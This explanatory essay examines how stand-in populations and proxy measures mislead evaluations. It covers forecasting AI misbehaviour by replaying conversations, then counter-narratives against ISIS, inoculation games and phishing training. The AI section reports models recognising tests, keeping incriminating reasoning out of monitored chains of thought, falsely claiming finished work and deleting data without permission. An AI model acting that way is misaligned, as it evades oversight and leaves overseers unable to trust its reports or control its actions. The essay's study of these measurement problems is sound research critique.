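A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify whole transcripts as tests or real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The copy relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

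A model may spot a test when asked but not think about it while working, so the team also had software search GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In two groups of tests for misconduct, the model wrote that someone was testing its behaviour in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about graders or oversight in 62% and 76% of samples in the same two groups, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the replay's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, as expected, since everything in a replayed conversation except the last reply comes from real use.

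### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million, recorded from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the one forecast to be better was actually better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help compare many models on many behaviours, but too unreliable for choosing between two models based on one result.

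Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and actual rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Replaying the conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But for the six behaviours most connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

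Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on forms of misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because ordinary chats show how a model would act when much is at stake, or because Petri's totals mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about what to refuse. Neither ranking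 has been compared with how the other companies' models behave in real use.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts before the outcome is known. The system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 contained experimental estimates, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has a fuller set for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model at the time. OpenAI forecasts that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies will break the harassment policy. Compared with GPT-5.5, it expects 40% more forbidden sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health (0.02%, down from 0.03%). These two changes were the only ones that passed a lenient statistical test, which did not correct for testing many categories at once, so one of them may be due to chance.

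According to the same card, OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could no longer fairly compare those earlier forecasts with the outcomes. A forecast can be checked only if the company measures the same way until the results are in.

In August, OpenAI again reported harmful content on challenging prompts, this time for an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, and also tested the model with simulated users designed to be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated model broke the self-harm policy in 9.9% of its replies to these users, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced, but that experiments in live use showed no increase. The simulated users may have exaggerated the problem, or the live experiments may have been too small to detect it. For GPT-5.4, the grader flagged self-harm problems in only about four real replies per 100,000, and detecting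 even a tripling of such a low rate takes a very large sample.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, applies the replay to coding work by the company's own staff. On 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That difference is too large to put down to luck, but there are two reasons to doubt its size:

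- Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion. This can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.
- The grader relied on the chain of thought, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the missing flags may therefore be misconduct that the grader could no longer see.

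OpenAI warns that these results don't directly measure how safe Astra is for outside customers, whose work differs from that of OpenAI's staff. Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Who is missing from the replay

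The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, coding work in Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. It also left out conversations with attachments, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide have a good reason to use temporary chats or refuse to share data, so the sample may underrepresent them. The "actual" rates came from the same filtered traffic, so comparing the forecasts with them can't show whether the forecasts hold for the traffic left out.

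Replayed conversations, like a fixed list of prompts, also miss very rare events. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This would help only if someone can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

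The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold. It found nothing new in 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. Even if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times in the sample, that result only rules out new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. The evidence that the audit works is that it found calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and the team already knew about it.

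Attackers who change tactics after a release are harder to predict, because the people in a replay can't react to the new model. Old logs contain attacks aimed at the old model's defences, so a replay would probably miss a weakness in GPT-5.4 that nobody had a reason to look for in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from day 7 to day 21 after release, so a trick that took a month to spread wouldn't have affected the forecast or the results.

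## Messages against ISIS tested on people who were not at risk

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it can see what its users do after a release. People who campaign against terrorist recruitment can rarely see what their audience does after seeing a message, so they also have to rely on stand-ins.

A *counter-narrative* is a message meant to discredit extremist propaganda. Governments turned to such messages after ISIS, the armed group that called itself the Islamic State, used online videos to help attract as many as 30,000 foreign fighters. Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), in *Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, give examples such as France's Stop Djihadisme and the FBI's Don't Be a Puppet, and note that researchers have rarely studied whether such campaigns do harm. Brookings' *Do counter narratives actually reduce violent extremism*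 suggests that governments like these campaigns anyway, partly because they keep attention on the extremists' ideology rather than the governments' own conduct.

Few people support ISIS, and those who do have good reason to hide it from researchers. A survey company can find several hundred ordinary Muslims far more easily. Testing a message on them assumes that if it lowers support among ordinary people, it will also do so among potential recruits. That is doubtful, because most ordinary people have no attachment to ISIS to defend.

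### Nine messages and one control text

Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, recruited 886 American Muslims through the survey company Qualtrics and randomly assigned each to one of ten short texts. Nine were counter-narratives, which combined three kinds of content with three sources:

- The social message described ruined schools and hospitals and the killing of women and children.
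- The political message called the fighters arrogant opportunists who lie to get power and money.
- The religious message quoted a verse of the Quran that likens taking one life to killing all of humanity.

The researchers attributed each message to the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector. The control, a tenth text, was a dry paragraph about the history of political thought. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I would consider joining this group", from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong).

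Overall, the counter-narratives slightly reduced support for ISIS (β = −0.107 standard deviations, p = 0.043). The control group averaged 3.39, about 0.4 points higher than the average for everyone else, assuming the ten groups were about equal in size. The political message reduced support the most, and the religious one had no significant effect. Only two of the nine texts significantly reduced support on their own compared with the control: the defector's political message, by 0.79 points, and the imam's social message, by 0.49.

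The researchers also examined how the messages affected people at greater risk of radicalisation. They identified these people by a personality trait called the *need for closure*, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. They concluded that the messages increased support for ISIS among people high in this trait (β = 0.154, p = 0.005).

### How an average can hide a backfire

The second result is an *interaction*, which means the effect of the message depends on who reads it. In the invented figures below, half the participants have a low need for closure and half have a high one.

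| Need for closure | Control text | Counter-narrative | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| High | 3.1 | 3.3 | +0.2 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.0 | −0.4 |

Someone who saw only the averages would recommend the message to everyone, although it makes half of its readers slightly more sympathetic to ISIS. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2 points. It would be the same if the message lowered support by 1.2 points among low scorers and had no effect on high scorers, so a significant interaction alone does not show a backfire.

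In a regression, the effect of the message on someone whose need for closure is N standard deviations above average is

b + dN,

where b is the effect at the average and d is the interaction. With the published estimates, b = −0.112 and d = 0.154. If the two are on the same scale, as they appear to be, the effect is −0.266 for someone one standard deviation below average and +0.042 for someone one standard deviation above. The estimated harm to high scorers is thus only about a sixth as large as the benefit to low scorers.

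Bélanger and colleagues report that five of the nine messages had a "boomerang effect". However, their follow-up tests examined whether need for closure was associated with support for ISIS within each group, which in the table above means comparing 2.7 with 3.3, and 3.7 with 3.1. A backfire would be the rise from 3.1 to 3.3, and the paper reports no test of that comparison.

The imam's social message was one of the two most successful texts, but it also counts as one of the five that backfired. The published averages and slopes imply that, for someone scoring one standard deviation above average, it changed support by somewhere between −0.05 and +0.2 points, depending on the units of the slopes. With about 89 people in each group, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The government's religious message is a better candidate for a real backfire, because its average effect was almost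 zero (β = −0.02). If it lowered support among low scorers, it must have raised support among high scorers.

All nine comparisons also used the same control group, in which people with a high need for closure supported ISIS somewhat less than the others, though not significantly. If that difference was due to chance, it pushed all nine tests in the same direction. The five significant results are therefore much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

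### Did the study find people at risk?

The study's title says that counter-narratives don't work for "their target audience", but nobody in the study was known to be at risk. The researchers defined risk by agreement with two statements, "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life" and "I dislike unpredictable situations". Many people with no interest in extremism would agree with both. Answers to the two statements had a correlation of only 0.41, so they are a rough measure even of a preference for structure and predictability.

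Earlier research gives the choice some support. Among people imprisoned for links to ISIS or to the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group, those with a higher need for closure were more supportive of suicide bombing. But a trait that distinguishes the most committed members of a terrorist group may not distinguish potential recruits from everyone else. In this study's control group, people with a high need for closure were no more supportive of ISIS than anyone else. The researchers also measured support only after people had read the texts, so they couldn't see how the messages affected those who already liked ISIS.

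This also raises a doubt about the proposed mechanism, *reactance*, which is the hostility people feel when someone threatens their freedom to think or act as they like. They may restore that freedom by doing the forbidden thing or holding the forbidden view more firmly. According to Bélanger and colleagues, people who need closure cling to their beliefs, so an attack on those beliefs provokes them. That would make sense for someone who already believes in ISIS's cause. It is less clear why people with no such belief to protect would react this way, unless they resented being told what to think. The study did not measure anger, counter-arguing or any other sign of reactance.

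The overall level of support is even harder to explain. Participants averaged 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, though most people would presumably choose 1 for every statement. If everyone had chosen either 1 or 7, about a third of these American Muslims would have had to endorse ISIS as strongly as the scale allowed. Careless answers could raise the average, but about two thirds of the sample would have had to answer at random if everyone else had chosen 1.

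Some participants may have misunderstood the questions, and some may have claimed to be Muslim to qualify for a paid survey. About half said they had a postgraduate degree, and more educated participants tended to support ISIS more. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was unusually educated and largely white, but they don't discuss the high support for ISIS or describe any checks for false or careless answers. Because they assigned the texts at random, bad data would not by itself create a difference between the groups, but it would leave us unsure whose opinions the messages had changed.

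### Does the policy advice follow?

The paper's abstract advises policy makers to avoid counter-narratives because they accelerate extremism. Its conclusion is milder, allowing them "only after careful consideration". The evidence doesn't support the stronger advice, even if we accept the backfire result. None of the three political messages backfired, and the one from a defector was the most effective of all nine messages. A government that believed every result in the paper would drop the religious messages and keep the political ones. The paper suggests choosing audiences more carefully, perhaps through one-to-one conversations, which is also hard to reconcile with avoiding counter-narratives altogether.

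No direct replication seems to have been published. A 2023 trial by Bélanger's team tested a live campaign aimed at Sunni Muslims and gave the reactance theory little support. Its results were small and mixed, according to *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024). One group that saw the campaign scored lower on Islamic extremism than the control group. Another apparently scored higher on extremism but lower on reactance, the opposite of what the theory would predict. Treacy and colleagues rated the trial's quality as low, so these results are not conclusive.

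Backfire effects have replicated poorly elsewhere. In a well-known study of political misinformation, corrections strengthened false beliefs among the most committed people. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Counter narratives and the backfire effect* reports that later studies failed to reproduce this, and advises caution in using the idea. A backfire among potential terrorists is still possible, and would be serious enough to justify looking for it. Bélanger and colleagues' results give a reason to test for it but little evidence that it happens.

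### What students can tell us about violence

The broadest evidence comes from *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020), a Campbell Collaboration systematic review of 19 studies, 12 of them randomised trials. Overall, the messages slightly reduced risk factors for radicalisation. They reduced hostility to other groups, favouritism towards one's own, and the sense that another group is physically dangerous, but did not clearly reduce unconscious bias or the feeling that another group threatens one's interests. Inoculation, which prepares people to argue against propaganda before they meet it, was among the techniques that helped.

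The heading of the review's plain-language summary reads "no effect on intent to act violently", but the text further down describes the evidence as inconclusive. The second description is fairer, because only three of the 19 studies measured anything the reviewers counted as a primary outcome, and even those measures were far removed from terrorism. One study measured support for military action in Muslim countries, a view that is legal and that many politicians hold.

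Most of the participants were students, with 12 studies set in universities and two in high schools. Many of the studies dealt with ordinary prejudice. One gave Romanians a favourable account of Hungarians, and another showed Americans a news clip of Muslims volunteering at Christmas. The finding that such material can soften opinions is useful, but both the people and the outcome were stand-ins. Applying it to terrorism assumes that a message that makes a student less prejudiced would also make a potential attacker less violent.

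Evaluations of real campaigns don't supply the missing evidence. Treacy and colleagues found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns that had actually run, and only four used any kind of randomisation. Many counted views, likes and comments instead. Say No to Terror, an anti-terrorism campaign in the Middle East, would have looked very successful if judged only by its 954,000 Facebook likes, but 60% of its 281 YouTube comments were negative and other people made 359 parody videos.

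One of the randomised trials, reported in *Fighting Violent Extremism With Narrative Intervention*, took place in 132 villages in Burkina Faso's Sahel region, where extremists were active. People in some of the villages listened to a radio drama in weekly sessions for 12 weeks, and they became less inclined to justify violence than people in the other villages. The 2,904 participants were far better stand-ins than American students because they lived near extremists. But the researchers didn't select them for sympathy with extremists, and the trial measured attitudes and intentions, not acts.

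### Reaching people who endorsed ISIS

Some researchers have sought out the target group directly. Speckhard, Shajkovci and colleagues, in *Bringing Down the Digital Caliphate*, searched Facebook in 2017 for Albanian phrases such as "soldier of Allah", then looked through the friends lists of the accounts they found. They soon identified 77 accounts that openly endorsed or promoted ISIS.

The team approached these accounts with four fake profiles. The male profiles used pictures of lions or masked soldiers, and the female ones used a woman in a burqa. The team planned to have all four befriend every account, so that if someone blocked the profile that posted the videos, the others could keep watching. This didn't work, partly because many accounts accepted only some of the requests, and partly because both the fake profiles and the accounts they approached kept disappearing.

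The videos showed ISIS defectors describing life inside the group. The makers gave the videos titles and opening screens that looked like ISIS propaganda to get past viewers' defences. Speckhard and colleagues found that they could reach the accounts and start discussions, but acknowledged they couldn't establish whether anyone's behaviour changed.

The study had no comparison group of similar accounts that didn't receive the videos. The researchers also didn't know who ran each account. It could have belonged to a police officer, a journalist or a recruiter who used several identities. If an account went quiet, its owner might have lost faith in ISIS, moved to a private messaging app or gone to prison.

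The measures of success were also ambiguous. The team counted likes, shares and comments, and regarded any engagement by a serious supporter as a success. An angry reply would therefore count in the video's favour, and a share by someone who hadn't watched to the end might too. ISIS followers have passed on such disguised videos as genuine ISIS material.

A control group would have helped only a little, because the study had just 77 accounts. Suppose the researchers had shown the videos to a random half of them, and half of the other group had still been endorsing ISIS months later. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the videos had cut the share among accounts that saw them to about 20%, which few messages of any kind could do.

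Bélanger's team randomly assigned 886 people to read messages against ISIS or a control text, but none were known ISIS supporters. Speckhard's team did reach apparent supporters but had no way to tell whether its videos worked. The traits that make someone likely to join ISIS, such as secrecy and distrust of outsiders, also make that person hard to enrol in a trial and to follow afterwards.

### When the target group is large and posts in public

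Researchers can sometimes avoid this trade-off if the harmful behaviour is common and visible. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, did so in a study of ethnic hatred in Nigeria. They identified 73,136 users of X who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice, and randomly assigned about half of them to receive adverts over 20 weeks. In each advert, Nigerian celebrities delivered a friendly 42-second message. The researchers counted hateful posts with a language model trained on Nigerian text, so they didn't have to rely on self-reports.

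Hateful posts fell by 2.5% among users assigned to the adverts. Fewer than half of these users received one, and hateful posts fell by an estimated 5.5% among those who did. Detecting such small changes takes tens of thousands of people, and researchers could not recruit that many ISIS supporters. The users assigned to the adverts also posted 4.6% less overall, so the adverts may have made people use X less without making their posts less hateful.

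Hateful posts fell by 3.2% among users whose earlier posts had been less hateful than the median, but did not change significantly among the more hateful half, so the benefit may not have reached the worst offenders. The two halves may still have responded similarly, since an effect in the more hateful half could have been too small or too variable to detect. There was also no clear sign of a backfire in that half, even though researchers had picked these users for their behaviour rather than for how they felt about unpredictable situations.

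Jahani and colleagues also looked at 400 people outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. The more of a person's audience the researchers had assigned to receive the adverts, the less the participants reposted that person's hateful material. A campaign might therefore limit a propagandist's reach without changing any committed supporter's mind. If that is its aim, the less committed audience is the right group to test.

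## Training people to resist manipulation: volunteers, field trials and real workplaces

*Inoculation* means showing people a weakened form of manipulation and explaining what is wrong with it, in the hope that they will recognise the real thing later. It is done before people encounter propaganda, whereas counter-narratives are meant to discredit propaganda they may already have seen. The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, partly to protect people from brainwashing.

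Ordinary volunteers are more plausible stand-ins here than they were for ISIS supporters, because inoculation is meant for people who have not yet been persuaded. But most volunteers will never hear from a recruiter, and judging an invented message in a survey is very different from resisting a real one.

### What a typical study measures

*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, by Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), has a typical design. The researchers paid 591 UK residents, 4.2% of them Muslim, for a 30-minute session. About half watched a five-minute animation about three misleading techniques: hasty generalisation, emotional language, and setting groups against each other. The rest watched a video about bitcoin and the origin of money. Immediately afterwards, everyone watched either an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video and rated it.

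The trained group found the videos less reliable and agreed with them less. The animation never mentioned Islam, yet it helped against both kinds of video, so people could apply the lesson to new material. But the researchers wrote the extremist videos themselves and used fewer negative emotional words than real ones do. In a small pilot, the scripts made nobody angry or distressed. This was ethical, but it means people practised resisting emotional manipulation on material that stirred little emotion.

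Braddock measured something closer to recruitment in *Vaccinating Against Hate*, an experiment with 357 people in the United States. Participants read an inoculation message or a control message, then a piece of left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. According to slides hosted by VOX-Pol (2024), a research network on online extremism, the participants came from an opt-in survey panel, and the inoculation message came from either a former extremist or a researcher.

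Inoculated participants found the extremist group less credible and felt more reactance, and both reactions were associated with a lower intention to support the group. Neither the messenger nor the ideology made a clear difference. Bélanger's team had blamed reactance when messages against ISIS backfired, but here it helped the inoculation, apparently because participants directed it at the propaganda. People who already sympathised with the group might direct it at the inoculation message instead, and an ordinary survey panel probably contains too few of them to test this.

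Lewandowsky and Yesilada point out that Braddock's messages rebutted specific claims from the same side as the propaganda that followed, so the protection might not extend to other claims. A real recruiter can use arguments the trainers didn't expect.

### From British volunteers to Iraq

The game Radicalise teaches people to recognise extremist recruiters' techniques instead of particular claims. The player becomes Chief Recruitment Officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, an absurd organisation that wants to blow up the polar ice caps. In about 15 minutes, the player finds a vulnerable person on social media, gains their trust, isolates them from friends and family, and pushes them towards a crime. Casting the player as the recruiter avoids telling vulnerable people that they are vulnerable, which might annoy them.

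*Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the game Radicalise with 291 paid volunteers in the UK, of whom 135 played it and 156 played Tetris. Before and after playing, the volunteers read six invented WhatsApp conversations between a recruiter and a potential recruit and rated how manipulative the recruiter was from 1 to 7. They also rated how vulnerable ten invented people were to recruitment.

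After the game, Radicalise players gave the recruiter's messages an average rating of 6.22, and Tetris players gave them 5.64. Saleh and colleagues report an effect size, *d*, of 0.71, which means the difference between the groups was 0.71 times the typical spread of scores within them. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Radicalise player would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Tetris player about 69% of the time.

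All six conversations were manipulative, so a player who had just become more suspicious of everyone would have scored as well as one who had learned to spot manipulation. Players did not become more likely to see vulnerability in the profiles of the two invented people who weren't at risk, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the study had no harmless conversations, so it couldn't test whether players had become more suspicious of messages in general.

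The volunteers were also reading someone else's conversation, with the recruiter's name and picture blacked out, whereas a real recruit might be hearing from someone they have trusted for weeks.

Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not target people vulnerable to radicalisation and can't tell whether the results reflect resistance to real extremist groups. They still argue that the ratings are a proxy for people's "ability and willingness" to refute manipulation. This is reasonable for ability but more doubtful for willingness, because a lonely person may recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway.

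Volunteers who were unmarried or had less trust in government rated the messages as less manipulative. Some earlier research links weak family ties and low trust to a higher risk of radicalisation, so the target group might respond differently. The researchers had not planned this analysis and warn against reading much into it.

Four of the five researchers then tested an inoculation game on 191 people in post-conflict regions of Iraq. BCG, the consulting firm where one of them works, summarises the results of this 2023 experiment in *Inoculating Against Extremist Persuasion Techniques*.

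| Outcome | UK volunteers | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting manipulative messages | Improved (d = 0.71) | Improved |
| Identifying vulnerable people | Improved (d = 0.81) | No effect |
| Confidence in their judgements | Improved (d = 0.41 to 0.45) | Just missed significance |

The result for messages therefore held, at least in direction, among people with much more reason to worry about recruiters. The largest effect in the UK disappeared, and the smaller sample can't easily explain that. If the two Iraqi groups were about equal in size, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.81. It would have had only about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, so the result for confidence could be due to bad luck.

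One possible explanation is that the signs of vulnerability in the game reflect life in Britain. Where war has left many people unemployed or cut off from their families, these circumstances may be weaker signs that a person is vulnerable. Whatever the reason, the British result would have badly misled a charity that wanted to train Iraqi teachers to notice pupils at risk.

Even in Iraq, the success was in spotting manipulation, and nobody followed the players to see whether they turned a recruiter away. A systematic review planned by Moreira de Carvalho, Ramos and colleagues (2026), *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*, may give a broader answer, but as of June they had published only the protocol.

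### A game that failed in India

In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of a game that applied the same principle to misinformation in general, and found no significant benefit. The team included Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who had helped to develop Radicalise, so inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the result.

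The researchers had gone to India because most earlier studies came from rich Western countries, and people elsewhere use different media and use them differently. A game that teaches players to judge posts may help less if the players are unused to such games, or if they get false stories from relatives in a family chat.

Another Indian study had a better result. In *Inoculation against conspiracy theories* (Iyengar, Gupta and Priya, 2023), participants who played Bad News, the Western game that inspired Radicalise, became better at detecting misinformation. But the researchers acknowledge that these participants were highly educated English speakers, unlike most Indians. The two studies used different games, so comparing them can't show that education explains the different results. Still, someone who had tested only the educated group might have concluded that such games work in India.

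In *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver (2026) distinguish *efficacy*, which means success in laboratory studies, from *effectiveness*, which means impact in the real world. Among the obstacles between the two, they list poor replication in the Global South and a lack of interventions tailored to their audience. Several of the others have nothing to do with culture:

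- People may refuse to take part, and researchers don't understand why.
- The benefits may be modest and limited to a small part of the relevant audience.
- Taking a test after the training may help people remember it, but people outside a study don't take the test.
- The training may have unintended effects, such as making people doubt true information as well.

An earlier paper on misinformation, *Beyond the headlines* (2024), adds that researchers rely too much on asking people to rate a series of headlines. It recommends giving as much weight to whether people want to use an intervention at all. This matters because the average benefit across a target group is

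r × e,

where r is the share of the group that receives the training and e is the average benefit to those who do. Most studies with volunteers estimate e. They usually pay people to sit through the training, so they reveal almost nothing about r.

### Adverts in real feeds

Short videos are easier to spread than games. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five and ran some as adverts on YouTube (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Viewers who answered a quiz question within 24 hours of watching were about 5 to 10 percentage points better than a control group at recognising the manipulation technique.

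A later campaign on Instagram seemed to do much better. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 with a 19-second video advert about emotional manipulation. The video used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. The researchers later showed users another invented headline and asked which of two answers described it. In the treatment group 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% in the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap was still about 22 points.

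Guessing would have given 50%, so the control group did worse than chance and the treated group only about 10 points better. A single question with two options can't show whether people had learned to recognise manipulation or had just become more likely to pick the answer that mentioned it.

The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people. Instagram's advertising system didn't allow true random assignment, and the researchers polled treated users only if they had watched at least half of the video. The researchers got 403 answers from each group, but they had to target 188,137 control users and only 45,285 treated users to do so. Treated users were therefore about four times as likely to answer, which casts doubt on van der Linden and colleagues' argument that the choice to answer the poll affected both groups equally.

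The effect did not decline over five months, which is suspicious for the same reason. If the treated group contained more attentive people, we would not expect the gap to shrink. In earlier research, the effect of another video about emotional manipulation faded within 48 hours. The Instagram team suggests that lessons about a single technique are easier to remember, but the earlier video was also about a single technique.

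A test on Twitter, now X, came much closer to studying the right people and measuring the right outcome. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, identified 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted at least one tweet classified as misinformation. They targeted some with an inoculation video and others with a video about children's learning, and found no meaningful difference in what the two groups posted and shared. In the pilot, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites.

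This doesn't show that the video failed, because the researchers estimate that only about 7.5% of the users were exposed to it. Twitter's privacy rules meant that the adverts targeted only some of the chosen users, and many of those never received one. If the video had made the exposed users 20% less likely to post unreliable links, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.5%. The researchers could also find significant effects, some in opposite directions, by looking at different periods around the start of the campaign, but they regard these as noise.

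Surveying real users is no easier. In *Can Individuals Be Inoculated against Fake News*, Hassan, Mansour and colleagues (2026) collected 21,697 accounts that had engaged with trending topics on X in Egypt, removed irrelevant ones, and invited the rest to an online experiment. They expected fewer than 1% to respond, so they also recruited university students. The final sample had 119 X users and 169 students. Training in scientific reasoning made participants less likely to believe false stories and less willing to share them, but most participants were students, the usual stand-ins for real users.

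### Simulated phishing at a hospital

Employers can reach people more easily than campaigners can, and many train their staff to resist *phishing*, emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The employer sends a harmless imitation, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. The email is a stand-in for a criminal's, but the people are the real target group, at work and busy with something else.

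In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns in 2023, which used ten different emails, or *lures*. The health system had randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked on a lure.

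On average, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The table shows six of the lures, with a simple average of the four trained groups.

| Lure | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
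| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two thirds but made almost no difference to the vacation email. The choice of lure mattered far more than the training. If a company sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December, its click rate would fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Some earlier studies that reported large benefits had no control group, so a change of lure could explain their results.

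The same problem limits what simulated phishing can predict. The click rate on a set of lures is a poor guide to the click rate on criminals' emails unless the lures are equally tempting. UC San Diego Health took its lures from a security company's library, while a criminal can keep rewriting an email until it works. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

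Other studies with more favourable results tested volunteers in laboratories, and in one of them people spent 15 minutes on the training. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who didn't fall for an email got no training that month, and in a typical campaign about 90% of staff were in this group. Compulsory training may not be enough either, since how recently employees had finished their annual security course was not significantly related to whether they clicked.

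People who completed an interactive session were later 19% less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish. This could be because they learned something or because careful people are more likely to finish their training. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since people who completed a plain page of advice did no better than those who closed it. But people had to answer every question to finish the interactive session and only click a button at the bottom to finish the page, so those who finished the session may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers leave open whether others would benefit if persuaded to finish.

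Even this large field study used simulated attacks. The security team set the email filters to let the lures through, while a criminal's message has to get past them. The researchers counted every click as a failure, though some people who click would stop before typing a password. They also didn't measure whether training made staff report suspicious emails sooner, which could protect colleagues who hadn't opened them yet. The results come from one organisation, but two earlier randomised studies elsewhere found no benefit or a slight harm.

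### When small effects add up

Defenders of training reply that a small average effect can matter in a large organisation. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), a trade magazine article, reports that the same health system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if the filter is 99.9% reliable, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through.

If each of these emails were as tempting as the average lure in the experiment, which 13.8% of untrained staff and 12.0% of trained staff clicked, training would prevent about 260 clicks a month and leave about 1,800. If every click does the organisation some harm, such as taking up an hour to check a laptop, preventing those 260 is a real benefit.

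Training is worth much less if the aim is to keep criminals out altogether. It would lower the chance of at least one break-in a month from about 87% to 84% if one click in 1,000 leads to a break-in, and from 2.0% to 1.8% if only one in 100,000 does. Ho and colleagues think technical defences, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, probably offer better value. These can protect people who have learned nothing from the training.

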